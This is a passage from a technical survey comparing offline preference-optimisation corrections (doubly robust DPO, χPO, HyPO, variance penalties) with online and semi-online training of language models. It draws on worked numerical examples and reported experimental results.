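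Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead train the policy to maximise a doubly robust estimate of its win rate against the policy that generated the pool, minus a KL penalty. A preference model first predicts how often new responses from π would beat the logged ones. Real verdicts then correct the prediction. If the preference model gives opposite predictions when the responses swap places, the correction for each record simplifies to

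½ · (w_c − w_r) · (1 − g)

where w_c and w_r are the ratios π/μ for the chosen and rejected responses, and g is the predicted chance of the verdict that the judge gave. In the four-response example, B and C have ratios of 1.01 and 5.49, and C should win 73% of the time. A win for C adds 0.60 to the estimate and a win for B subtracts 1.64, so the corrections average to zero if the prediction is right. The formula adds and subtracts single ratios instead of multiplying two, which makes it less noisy than the pair weight w.

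The method requires finite ratios, so it doesn't help with D, which μ never produces. When μ is unknown, Xu and colleagues estimate it by training a model to imitate the pool's responses. In practice they also clip large ratios, so the correction no longer fully cancels the preference model's errors. The objective shares IPO's dependence on the pool, because a better estimate of the win rate doesn't change which responses the policy is compared against.

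Some "robust" versions of DPO address a different problem. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) protects against noisy verdicts but assumes that the prompts and responses are reliable. If judges prefer a response 80% of the time and the policy already agrees, its loss might use a win rate of 67% instead, which makes the policy less confident. This adjustment can't compensate for rare or missing comparisons.

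### Penalising uncertain estimates

Reweighting has a further problem when training searches over many policies. Some policies have much noisier estimates than others, and the one with the highest estimate may simply have been lucky. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, subtract a penalty for this noise. For scores between 0 and 1, the objective is

maximise: (average of score × clipped weight) − λ · √( Var / n )

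where Var is the variance of the weighted scores, n the number of records and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 400 records give one policy an estimate of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a more distant policy an estimate of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 3. The standard errors are 0.025 and 0.15. With λ = 1, the first policy scores 0.575 and the second 0.50, so training prefers the safer one.

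This method works without full coverage, provided the logging policy sampled good responses often enough. It treats missing responses as the worst possible, so it can't identify a good one among them. If λ makes the penalty so strong that every well-covered policy scores below zero, the method will select a policy that avoids all logged responses, because that policy's estimate and variance are both zero.

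For scores between 0 and 1, this variance is never larger than the average squared weight, which is

C(π) = sum over y of π(y | x)² / μ(y | x)

C is also the average of π/μ over responses sampled from π, and the effective sample size is roughly n/C. Several later methods penalise C, or something close to it, instead of estimating the variance.

Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, describe a search-ranking version that measures how a ranker divides users' attention among documents. Let Z be the total examination chance over all ranks, N the number of searches, and C the same formula applied to each document's share of Z under the new and old rankers. The objective is

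maximise: estimated clicks − √( (Z/N) · ((1 − δ)/δ) · C )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the ranker's true performance is at least as high as this value.

Suppose a page has two results, and users always examine the first but examine the second a quarter of the time. The old ranker puts the news article, with relevance 0.4, above the encyclopedia page, with relevance 0.6. Swapping them would raise expected clicks per search from 0.55 to 0.70, but also raise C from 1 to 3.25. With δ = 0.05, the extra penalty is about 3.9/√N. If the click estimates are accurate, the method makes the swap only after about 680 searches.

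The guarantee depends on the position-based click model. Gupta and colleagues extended the guarantee to doubly robust estimates and trust bias, which gave better rankings sooner but could still make rankings worse when users behaved in unexpected ways. They therefore proposed proximal ranking policy optimization, which does not reward the new ranker for placing a document much higher than the old ranker did. This limits how far performance can fall without any assumption about users, and in their experiments it never fell noticeably, even with adversarial clicks. Both methods assume that staying close to the old ranker is safe. They also depend on splitting a ranking into documents, which has no direct equivalent for a whole response.

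### Limiting the density ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to language models in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They assume that the reference policy generated the pool, so C uses the ratio π/π_ref. They prove that, up to a constant factor, the average reward error on π's responses is at most √C times the root-mean-square error on the pool. Penalizing C therefore directly targets uncertainty about the rewards of π's responses.

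The KL divergence can be small even when this danger is present. In the earlier example where 2% of samples had a ratio of e⁵⁰, the KL divergence is only about 1, but C is about 10²⁰. C is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence up to a constant shift and scale, so the method is called χ²-preference optimization, or χPO.

The method changes one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π/π_ref, χPO uses

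φ(z) = z + log z

It also clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. The two functions behave similarly below z = 1, but φ grows much faster above it, so a small increase in probability can represent a large reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest ratio is roughly 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under a KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

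Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a safe response that has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half the reference policy's output. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1, while the other and all remaining output have a reward of 0. Both rare responses are missing from the pool about 14% of the time, and training may then mix up their rewards. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, a model trained with DPO produces the bad rare response 96% of the time, while one trained with χPO produces it 0.5% of the time and the safe response 99% of the time.

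Their theorem is a guarantee about every comparison policy π′. With a suitable β, the shortfall in reward is at most about

constant · √( C(π′) · log(number of candidate policies / δ) / n )

The trained policy is therefore competitive with any policy that the pool covers well, even if other candidates are badly covered. DPO's guarantee, by contrast, depends on the worst-covered candidate. A common remedy is to add a loss term that trains the policy to imitate the reference policy's responses, but this does not give the same protection in general. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on χPO to handle privacy and corrupted labels.

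The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the ideal β depends on C(π′), which is unknown. The theorem also assumes that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range for every response, but the loss clips them only for logged pairs. If another model generated the pool, distance from π_ref is the wrong measure.

The four-response example shows both this last problem and a drawback of caution. Suppose a reward model correctly scores A, B and C, and the penalty combines χ² and KL with β = 1, as in χPO. If the reward model wrongly gives D a score of 6, the best policy produces D 40% of the time, compared with 94% under the KL penalty alone. This is safer, but 40% is still far too high for a response that nobody has judged. If the reward model gives D its true score of 3, the policy produces D only 21% of the time, compared with 43% under the KL penalty alone.

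### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), from Song and colleagues, addresses DPO's failure to control responses outside the pool. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Compute the DPO loss on a batch of logged comparisons.
2. Generate new responses to prompts from the dataset with the current policy.
3. Use log(π/π_ref) on those responses to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence.
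4. Update the policy to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times the KL divergence.

As in RLHF, the fresh samples show any drift towards unlogged responses. They need no labels or reward model, but generating them takes time.

The table gives results for summarisation, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
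| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did and had a higher win rate, though still lower than PPO's. In a chat experiment that trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

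HyPO assumes local coverage, but a KL penalty cannot enforce it, as the example with a ratio of e⁵⁰ shows. The penalty also does not depend on response quality, so it discourages a good unlogged response as much as a bad one.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | Information needed | Bias removed | Price in variance or caution | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio weights on pairs | Probabilities of logged responses under μ and π | Poor fit to the current policy's responses | Very noisy, or almost no correction after flattening | Equal weights work as well |
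| WPO | Token probabilities under π | Mismatch with π, but only if μ is uniform | Largely ignores pairs that π finds unlikely | Kinds of answer already common in the pool gain the most weight |
| Doubly robust loss | Ratios, a preference model and new unlabelled responses | Errors in the preference model or in μ, but not both | Noise from large ratios, or bias from clipping | Results change sharply with the clipping limit |
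| Variance or exposure penalty | Propensities, with scores or clicks | Favouring policies with lucky estimates | Stays near the old policy when data is scarce | Live performance falls below the guaranteed level |
| χPO | The reference policy, which must have generated the pool | Overconfidence about rarely logged responses | Good but rare responses gain little | New samples have ratios far above 1 + R/β |
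| HyPO | New unlabelled responses and the reference policy | Drift towards unlogged responses | Generation time and less movement in any direction | KL is low, but a few samples have huge ratios |

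## Weighing the evidence on offline and online training

Most of the corrections in the last section rework judgements already in the pool, whereas online training adds judgements of the model's own new responses. Online training usually produces a better model, but it can take many times as much computing, and researchers disagree about why it works.

### An experiment at Google DeepMind

Much of the debate goes back to Tang and colleagues. They used four sets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena. The experiment had four steps:

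1. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human verdicts and relabelled all the pairs with it. From then on, this model stood in for people.
2. They trained a 770-million-parameter policy to imitate both responses in every pair. This was the starting model.
3. In the offline runs, they trained the starting model on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss.
4. In the online runs, they first trained a smaller preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same relabelled pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the smaller model picked the winner, and the same IPO loss updated the policy.

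Tang and colleagues then used the golden model to compare each trained policy with a fixed, very strong policy on 2,048 prompts. They compared the trained policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model because some runs move much further from it than others.

In both kinds of run, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in what it had learned from. At equal divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarisation and helpfulness and small for the other two. The tuning favoured the offline runs, because their results pool several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting. However, the online runs needed more computing, which a comparison at equal KL divergence does not account for.

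### The same data in a different order

Online training may do better because its data is better, since it includes responses from every stage of training. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved the training data from an online run, 4,000 batches of 32 pairs with their verdicts, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on it. Using the data in its original order reproduces the online run almost exactly, because every update is the same. Using it in random order gave results little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online run. Slight shuffling did no harm.

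For small policies trained with IPO, then, something besides the responses and verdicts in the online run contributes to its advantage. This is consistent with the coverage theorems, which trace the weakness of offline training to responses missing from the pool. The theorems show that poor coverage can make DPO fail, but they don't show that equal coverage gives equal results. Their guarantees also apply only to a policy that already predicts the pool's comparisons well, which a few thousand updates may not achieve.

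Shuffling also reduces the share of each batch that is relevant to the current policy. If a pair is useful only when the model generated it within 400 updates before or after the current one, every pair in the online run is useful. In the shuffled run, only about 20% of each batch is useful in the middle of training, and about 10% at the start and end. The whole file covers the relevant responses, but most of each batch consists of responses that the policy no longer gives or does not give yet.

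The choice of loss further complicates the test, because IPO's objective depends on which responses the policy's own are compared against. In the shuffled file, these comparison responses are a fixed mixture of weak early ones and strong late ones, while in the online run they come from the current policy. The two methods could therefore produce different policies even with unlimited training.

Other results from the same study are more compatible with coverage as an explanation. With a simpler loss that only trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair, training on the shuffled file did about as well as training online. Tang and colleagues also tried policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. As size increased, the gap between the shuffled and online runs narrowed considerably on two of the three datasets. The gap between ordinary offline training and online training also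 narrowed, but more slowly.

### Stronger responses and better classifiers

To test whether the original pool was too weak, Tang and colleagues had the final online policies generate both responses in every pair and the golden model label them. Offline training on these strong responses improved the starting model only slightly.

They regard this as a failure of IPO's theory because they take the theory to predict a policy better than the one that generated the pool. The theory doesn't guarantee that, because the objective also penalises distance from the starting model. With β = 0.1, a strong policy at a KL divergence of 10 has an objective of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 against its own responses. The untrained starting model has no KL penalty, so its objective is at least zero even if it loses every comparison. The policy that maximises the objective might therefore lose to the strong one.

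Further trials suggest that how close the responses are to the starting model matters more than their quality. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model or something close to it. Pairing responses from an early and a late stage of online training gave a larger difference in quality but did not help.

Tang and colleagues also asked whether online training works better because a separate preference model predicts preference labels more accurately than a policy does. The preference models were more accurate, but an offline policy's accuracy on the dataset had little correlation with the quality of its responses. The online policies generated better responses than the offline ones even though their implicit rewards predicted the dataset's labels no better than chance.

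Accurate judgement may still be important, because a policy's accuracy on old pairs is separate from a preference model's accuracy on the new responses it judges during online training. The preference models became less accurate on those new responses as the policy moved away from the original data, which may partly explain why the win rate eventually fell.

### How online training can help without new human judgements

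The reward model in the online runs learned only from pairs that the offline runs also used. By the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model therefore cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and generating more responses adds none if no person judges them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and RLHF give the same policy under ideal conditions. The optimisation must be exact, the policy must be able to represent the solution, and the reward model must be able to express exactly the same rewards as the policy. The result then holds for any amount of data and any coverage.

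The earlier example with responses E, F and G shows how online training can still help when these conditions fail. In the pool dominated by E and G, DPO made the policy worse, although a separate reward model could learn the true rewards from the same comparisons. If the policy then generates its own pairs and the reward model labels them, DPO reaches an average reward of 2.36 without any new human judgements, compared with 1.87 on the original pool. The original pool contained the necessary information, but a policy with one parameter could not use it well when the pairs were in their original proportions.

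In that example, the reward model can represent something the policy cannot. Swamy and colleagues propose an explanation that applies even when both are neural networks of the same size.

### Whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy

Their explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. They compare it to a maze, where a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. Because training tends to find simple functions first, a reward model may need fewer comparisons than a policy. Online training then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward.

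Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, express the difference in terms of tokens. The policy must assign each partial response a value that depends on how the reference policy would continue it:

value = β · log( average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations )

Suppose β is 1, and a correct answer has a reward of 2 and a wrong one 0. The reference policy reaches the correct answer 80% of the time after one opening sentence and 20% of the time after another. The values of these openings are 1.81 and 0.82. A reward model only needs to recognise a correct answer, but a policy also has to learn that the first opening's value is 0.99 higher, even though neither opening receives any reward by itself.

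Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models. In the single round of their "online" method, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the original comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. This beat offline DPO with the same number of updates. A much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, so the advantage did not come from the volume of data.

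They also predicted that online training's advantage would disappear if judging were as hard as writing. In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, and another round of online training raised its win rate by at most about one percentage point. The other test used ROUGE-L as the reward, and online training gave no improvement. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a human-written summary, so a good judge would need to know that summary and could copy it.

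Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also have other explanations. A pool covers two-word summaries better than full ones because there are far fewer plausible ones, so coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the human summary cannot reliably score new summaries, so online training would fail whatever its usual advantage.

Another of their experiments suggests that a reward model's labels are not enough by themselves. For offline DPO, the starting model generated all the pairs and GPT-4o labelled them. Training on new pairs from the starting model, labelled by a reward model, did no better, but another round with responses from the DPO-trained model helped. In this case, the gain seems to have depended on responses from an improved policy.

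### Separating better labels from new responses

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested how much a separate preference model can contribute without any new responses. Their method, DP3O, trains a preference model on the pool and then replaces the hard label in the DPO loss with a softer target:

target = α + (1 − α) · (predicted chance that the chosen response wins)

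With α = 0.5 and a predicted chance of 70%, the policy learns to prefer the chosen response with probability 85% instead of 100%. The method changes the labels but keeps the original responses.

The experiment compared this method with ordinary DPO and with three rounds of generating, judging and retraining. All three methods used Pythia 2.8B and the same HH-RLHF comparisons, relabelled by a larger reward model whose labels were treated as the ground truth. The experiment was also repeated with some labels flipped at random. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

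| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 66.0% | 52.1% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 71.4% | 54.2% | 1.55 |
| Three rounds of new responses | 84.3% | 67.2% | 16.8% | 2.67 |

With no labels flipped, the win rates against the dataset's chosen responses were 47.9%, 53.2% and 61.1%. DP3O closes about half of the gap between DPO and the three-round method, averaged over the two opponents. So in this experiment, better labels explain roughly half of the advantage, and the rest probably comes from the new responses.

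A separate preference model may give better labels because it is less able to memorise mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, a policy trained with DPO could memorise all the labels, while a preference model built on the same network did no better than chance.

This resistance has limits. If the better response normally wins 73% of the time, flipping 45% of the labels lowers that to 52%. The preference model then has almost nothing to learn from, but the three-round method still treats its predictions as certain and trains on the pairs that model scores as most different. The resulting model was much worse than the starting one.

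### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

Shi and colleagues worked out what happens with unlimited data when one of the two models cannot represent its target.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the ideal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
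| No | No | Either can win |

The second row includes the example with E, F and G. In the third row, RLHF loses information by passing it through a reward model that is too simple. If both models are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO give equally good policies, but an online version of DPO can beat either method. That version gets true preferences for the new responses, so its advantage does not help explain the same-information puzzle.

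Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by freezing some layers of 774-million-parameter GPT-2 models. They compared RLHF with online DPO rather than with training on a fixed pool. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy, and online DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model. When they froze layers in both, RLHF did worse, probably because they had frozen more of the reward model.

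With limited data, a reward model can have a statistical advantage over a DPO policy even if both can represent their targets. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the squared error of a suitable reward estimator shrinks like k · log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are about 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. DPO lacks the advantage because the value of the first token also depends on how the reference policy continues the response, which can involve every feature. However, the reward estimator relies on the assumption that few features matter, which ordinary reward-model training does not make.

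These results count against the idea that offline methods are better when labels are scarce. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) might suggest that idea, because it describes online RLHF as superior particularly when many online labels are available. But Shi and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and with the smaller samples a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO did. When Swamy and colleagues cut their summarisation data to small fractions of its full size, the online method kept a lead of 10 to 12 percentage points. Very noisy labels, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, are a better-supported reason to prefer offline training.

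### Keeping control of the model's own responses

Online training also detects changes in the model's behaviour that training on a fixed pool cannot. Suppose training has raised the probability of a bad response to 10%, and that response is not in the pool, so an offline run would never evaluate it. When the policy generates two responses to a prompt online, at least one will be the bad one 19% of the time, so the reward model will soon score it.

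Swamy and colleagues doubt that this control explains the whole gap. They point out that DPO still performs worse than fully online methods when a KL penalty on fresh samples is added, as in HyPO. This is good evidence that a KL penalty is not enough. Their own offline and online runs also used the same regularisation, but this is weaker evidence because the same loss has different effects on different data. It directly constrains the probabilities of the policy's current responses in an online run, but those of old responses in an offline run.

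*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares offline DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on a task where the model's output had to follow a fixed format. GRPO is an online method that generates several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. With a low β, a model trained with offline DPO lost the ability to produce valid output. The model trained with GRPO kept the format, because every invalid output received a score of −1. Online sampling made that penalty possible, but the explicit format score also helped, so the experiment does not measure the effect of sampling alone.

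New responses also make the comparisons more relevant to the current policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that, with large enough batches, each update improves coverage of the ideal policy's responses, which makes the next update more accurate. But Zhao and colleagues caution that online comparisons include only responses the model generates. If the model almost never produces a good response, online training may not find it either.

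### Where the gap is small or reversed

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller difference between DPO and PPO, an online method. The study used a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model and five preference datasets, and trained PPO's reward model on exactly the pairs that DPO used. PPO scored higher with all five datasets, but its average lead across 11 benchmarks was only 0.7 points. With DPO, the choice of dataset made a difference of more than six points.

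The differences in some categories were larger than the average gap. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO led by 3.4 points. The average gap is small partly because preference training hardly changes some of the abilities in the benchmarks, such as factual knowledge.

A higher-scoring reward model also did not reliably produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues trained one reward model on a broader mixture of data, which raised its score on a test of reward models from 61.0 to 79.8. The policy trained with it had a slightly lower average score, 61.6 compared with 62.2. As in the DeepMind experiment, accuracy in classifying a fixed set of responses was a poor predictor of the quality of new ones.

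The benefit of online training can also depend on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. At 0.5 billion parameters, an online method got 32.5% right, slightly less than the best offline methods, and cost 46 times as much. At 1.5 billion parameters, the online method got 58.0%, while ordinary DPO averaged 49.8%. The larger model solved enough problems during training to learn from its own successes. None of 19 other versions of DPO was significantly better than ordinary DPO.

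In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO did better than the online version, though both used the same external reward model. The offline version improved by about 0.6 on the study's scale within 200 steps and kept that gain, while the online version stayed within 0.2 of its starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. That explanation is plausible here, but the next experiment shows that an external reward model does not always cause this failure.

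### Comparisons on larger models

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for general chat, where an external reward model scored the responses. For offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses before training began. They reported chat results as a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and a score on Arena-Hard, a similar test.

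| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3% | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 55.0% | 54.3 |

The gap between offline and online training is very large in chat, even though the offline responses came from the initial model. This supports the older finding that a pool becomes less useful as the policy changes, and shows that the problem persists at 8 billion parameters. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly overall, so generating new responses mattered more than the choice between these two losses.

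These runs don't test the same-information puzzle, however. The answer checker and the external reward model judged every new response, so online training used many judgements that were not available to the offline run. A team whose only judgements come from an old pool should not expect the same advantage.

The strongest challenge to the need for online data comes from Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with responses either from other models or from the policy as it learned. The same reward model labelled both sets. With ordinary losses, the online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline ones. Two changes to the losses closed the gap without any new responses:

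- At every update, they replaced the reference policy with the version of the policy from just before that update.
- They limited each token's probability ratio between the policy and the reference to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss.

Most of the improvement came from updating the reference policy, though matching online training required both changes. Ackermann and colleagues' ablation with PPO suggested the same. With GRPO, the modified offline version trained more than six times as fast as the online one.

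Liu and colleagues derive their changes from prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, but they did not test how people perceive a model's responses. A simpler explanation for the gain is that a fixed reference policy becomes a poor anchor once the model has moved away from it. Updating the reference also lets the model move further from its starting point. The experiment gave each method the same number of examples but did not compare the models at equal KL divergence, so some of the gain may come from this extra movement.

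The result also depends on the pool. Training on the quarter of the data to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. This agrees with the DeepMind finding that offline responses work best when they are close to what the starting model would write. A team can therefore check its pool before starting online training by computing the average log-probability per token of each stored response under the starting model, which requires no new labels.

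## Adding new responses during training

If a pool lacks the responses a team needs, weights and penalties cannot add them. The team has to generate new responses and have them judged. It must choose which model generates them, how often to update that model, how many judgements to collect and who gives them.

### How one batch improves the next

Suppose a model asks a clarifying question in 1% of its responses to vague prompts. People prefer a response with a question to one without 73% of the time, so its reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.2, the ideal policy asks a question 60% of the time. A comparison gives information about how the question affects reward only if exactly one of the two responses contains it. When the model writes both responses, this happens in about 20 of every 1,000 pairs. If training on those 20 raises the model's rate of asking to 10%, the next 1,000 pairs will include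 about 180 such pairs.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves a general version of this effect. Its coverage measure, C, is the variance of a feature under the ideal policy divided by its variance under the policy that generates the responses, for whichever combination of features gives the largest ratio. In the example, C is 24 when the model asks 1% of the time and 2.7 when it asks 10% of the time. The algorithm is DPO in rounds:

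1. Generate two responses to each of n prompts with the current policy.
2. Get a verdict on each pair.
3. Run DPO on the new pairs, still using the original reference policy.
4. Return to step 1 with the resulting policy.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- Verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model and reflect people's true preferences.
- The policy is a linear softmax, which means that it gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(θ·φ), where φ is a fixed list of features and θ a list of adjustable weights. Some θ gives the ideal policy exactly.
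- The ideal policy's responses vary in every feature, and coverage changes fairly smoothly with distance from that policy.
- Each batch is larger than a threshold proportional to C.

After one round, the distance between the policy's weights and the ideal ones satisfies

(new distance)² ≤ (A/n) · C

where A collects the constants. C itself is at most exp(2 · old distance), so a smaller error in one round means better coverage in the next. The table treats both bounds as exact, with a starting distance of 3 and A/n = 0.005.

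| Round | C at the start | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.078 |

A single batch four times as large, all from the starting policy, would leave a distance of 0.71.

Let ε be the acceptable distance. On the hardest problems, any method that uses only pairs from the starting policy needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε², where C is the starting value. On-policy DPO can overcome the same poor coverage with about C · ln(1/ε) comparisons. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two counts are 10,000C and about 4.6C.

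The overall reduction is smaller because on-policy DPO also needs about R²/ε² comparisons however good the coverage is, where R is the largest distance that θ may move from its starting point. With R = 3 and C = 403, offline training needs about 4 million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs about 90,000, a reduction by a factor of 45 rather than 2,000. Both methods also need roughly C comparisons before they can learn anything reliable.

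The experiments agree with the theory but don't test the rates. Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. One round of DPO on its own responses raised this to 39.8%, a second to 43.2% and a third to 45.4%. Three passes over the first round's pairs gave 41.3%. In a summarisation experiment with Pythia 1.4B, the first pass over a fixed batch helped but later passes made the model worse, while new responses brought large gains. In both experiments, the run with new responses used several times as many labels, so the results don't show how the two approaches would compare with an equal number.

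### Choosing which pairs to judge

The same paper proposes a sampler that needs only two rounds. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed before training. For each prompt, the design sets the probabilities of the responses so that no response has features too unusual for the batch, using a score similar to the earlier measure of distance from a pool. It then chooses prompts in a similar way. In the clarifying question example, the design would put a question in half of its responses, which would make half of its pairs informative.

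The designed half makes the first estimate accurate enough that the second round's policy has good coverage. The number of comparisons needed is then about d · R²/ε² for d features, regardless of the initial value of C. But computing the design requires a list of possible responses to every prompt, which nobody has for a language model. The paper does not test this sampler on a language model.

A more practical alternative is to generate many responses and pay for judgements only on the most useful pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose the distribution D over pairs that minimises

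trace( I · Σ_D⁻¹ )

Σ_D measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction in which the policy's parameters could move, and I measures how much an error in that direction would change the policy. The criterion therefore favors pairs that are informative about the directions where errors would change the policy most. Under the paper's assumptions, the DPO policy's shortfall is provably proportional to this trace divided by the number of labels, and no other estimator can do better by more than a constant factor. Both matrices depend on the unknown ideal policy, so in practice the starting policy takes its place.

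In simulations with 200 prompts and 16 candidate responses each, this design reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with Dope, an earlier design method, and by about 60% compared with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. Picking responses according to the starting policy's probabilities did badly because it mostly compared common responses with one another. Han and colleagues also selected half of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF to train Pythia 2.8B. The resulting model had a higher win rate than one trained on an arbitrary half at all three sampling temperatures they tried.

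This kind of selection also changes the mix of pairs in the pool. The mix matters when the policy cannot fit every comparison, so the builder should save each pair's probability under D.

### How often to refresh the generator

Generating responses with the latest policy is slow because training has to wait for each batch. Lanchantin and colleagues tested a compromise, semi-online DPO, in which a copy of the model generates the responses and the trainer refreshes that copy only every s updates. The table shows accuracy on held-out NuminaMath problems for models trained on mathematics, and two GPT-4o-judged chat scores for models trained on real users' prompts.

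| Generator refreshed | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (offline) | 36.4% | 38.3% | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 39.3% | Unstable | Unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 39.4% | 59.4% | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | Not reported | 60.7% | 49.8 |
| Every update (online) | 39.6% | 60.1% | 50.4 |

On mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates gave nearly all of the gain from online training. Chat needed more frequent refreshes, perhaps because 100 updates covered the 1,000 chat prompts about three times. Refreshing every 10 updates almost matched online training on AlpacaEval 2 but closed only about 40% of the gap on Arena-Hard. With an older GPT-4 as the judge, the Arena-Hard scores were much closer, at 61.1 and 62.8.

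Semi-online training reduces waiting time but not the number of judgements needed. The chat runs used about 31 prompts per update for 1,500 updates, or roughly 47,000 pairs. A team using human judges would need about 310 new labels before each of the 150 refreshes. The usual approach with slower judges is iterative DPO, which trains on a whole batch before generating the next.

Teams that run several rounds must also decide whether to update the reference policy. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference and fully optimises the same rewards, K rounds produce a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(K · r/β), the same as one round with β divided by K. In the earlier example with four responses, D's share would rise from 43% after one round to 90% after three. *Coverage Improvement* observed a mild form of this problem with REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward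 scores. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Subtracting the reward that the policy had already learned kept the win rate rising to 44.1%. However, in the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, a fixed reference made responses more likely to collapse to very short ones.

### Mixing new and stored responses

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to add some new responses to an existing pool. Pan and colleagues did this with two sets of UltraFeedback pairs, one with high-quality chosen responses and one with low-quality ones. They used new responses from the model being trained as rejected responses.

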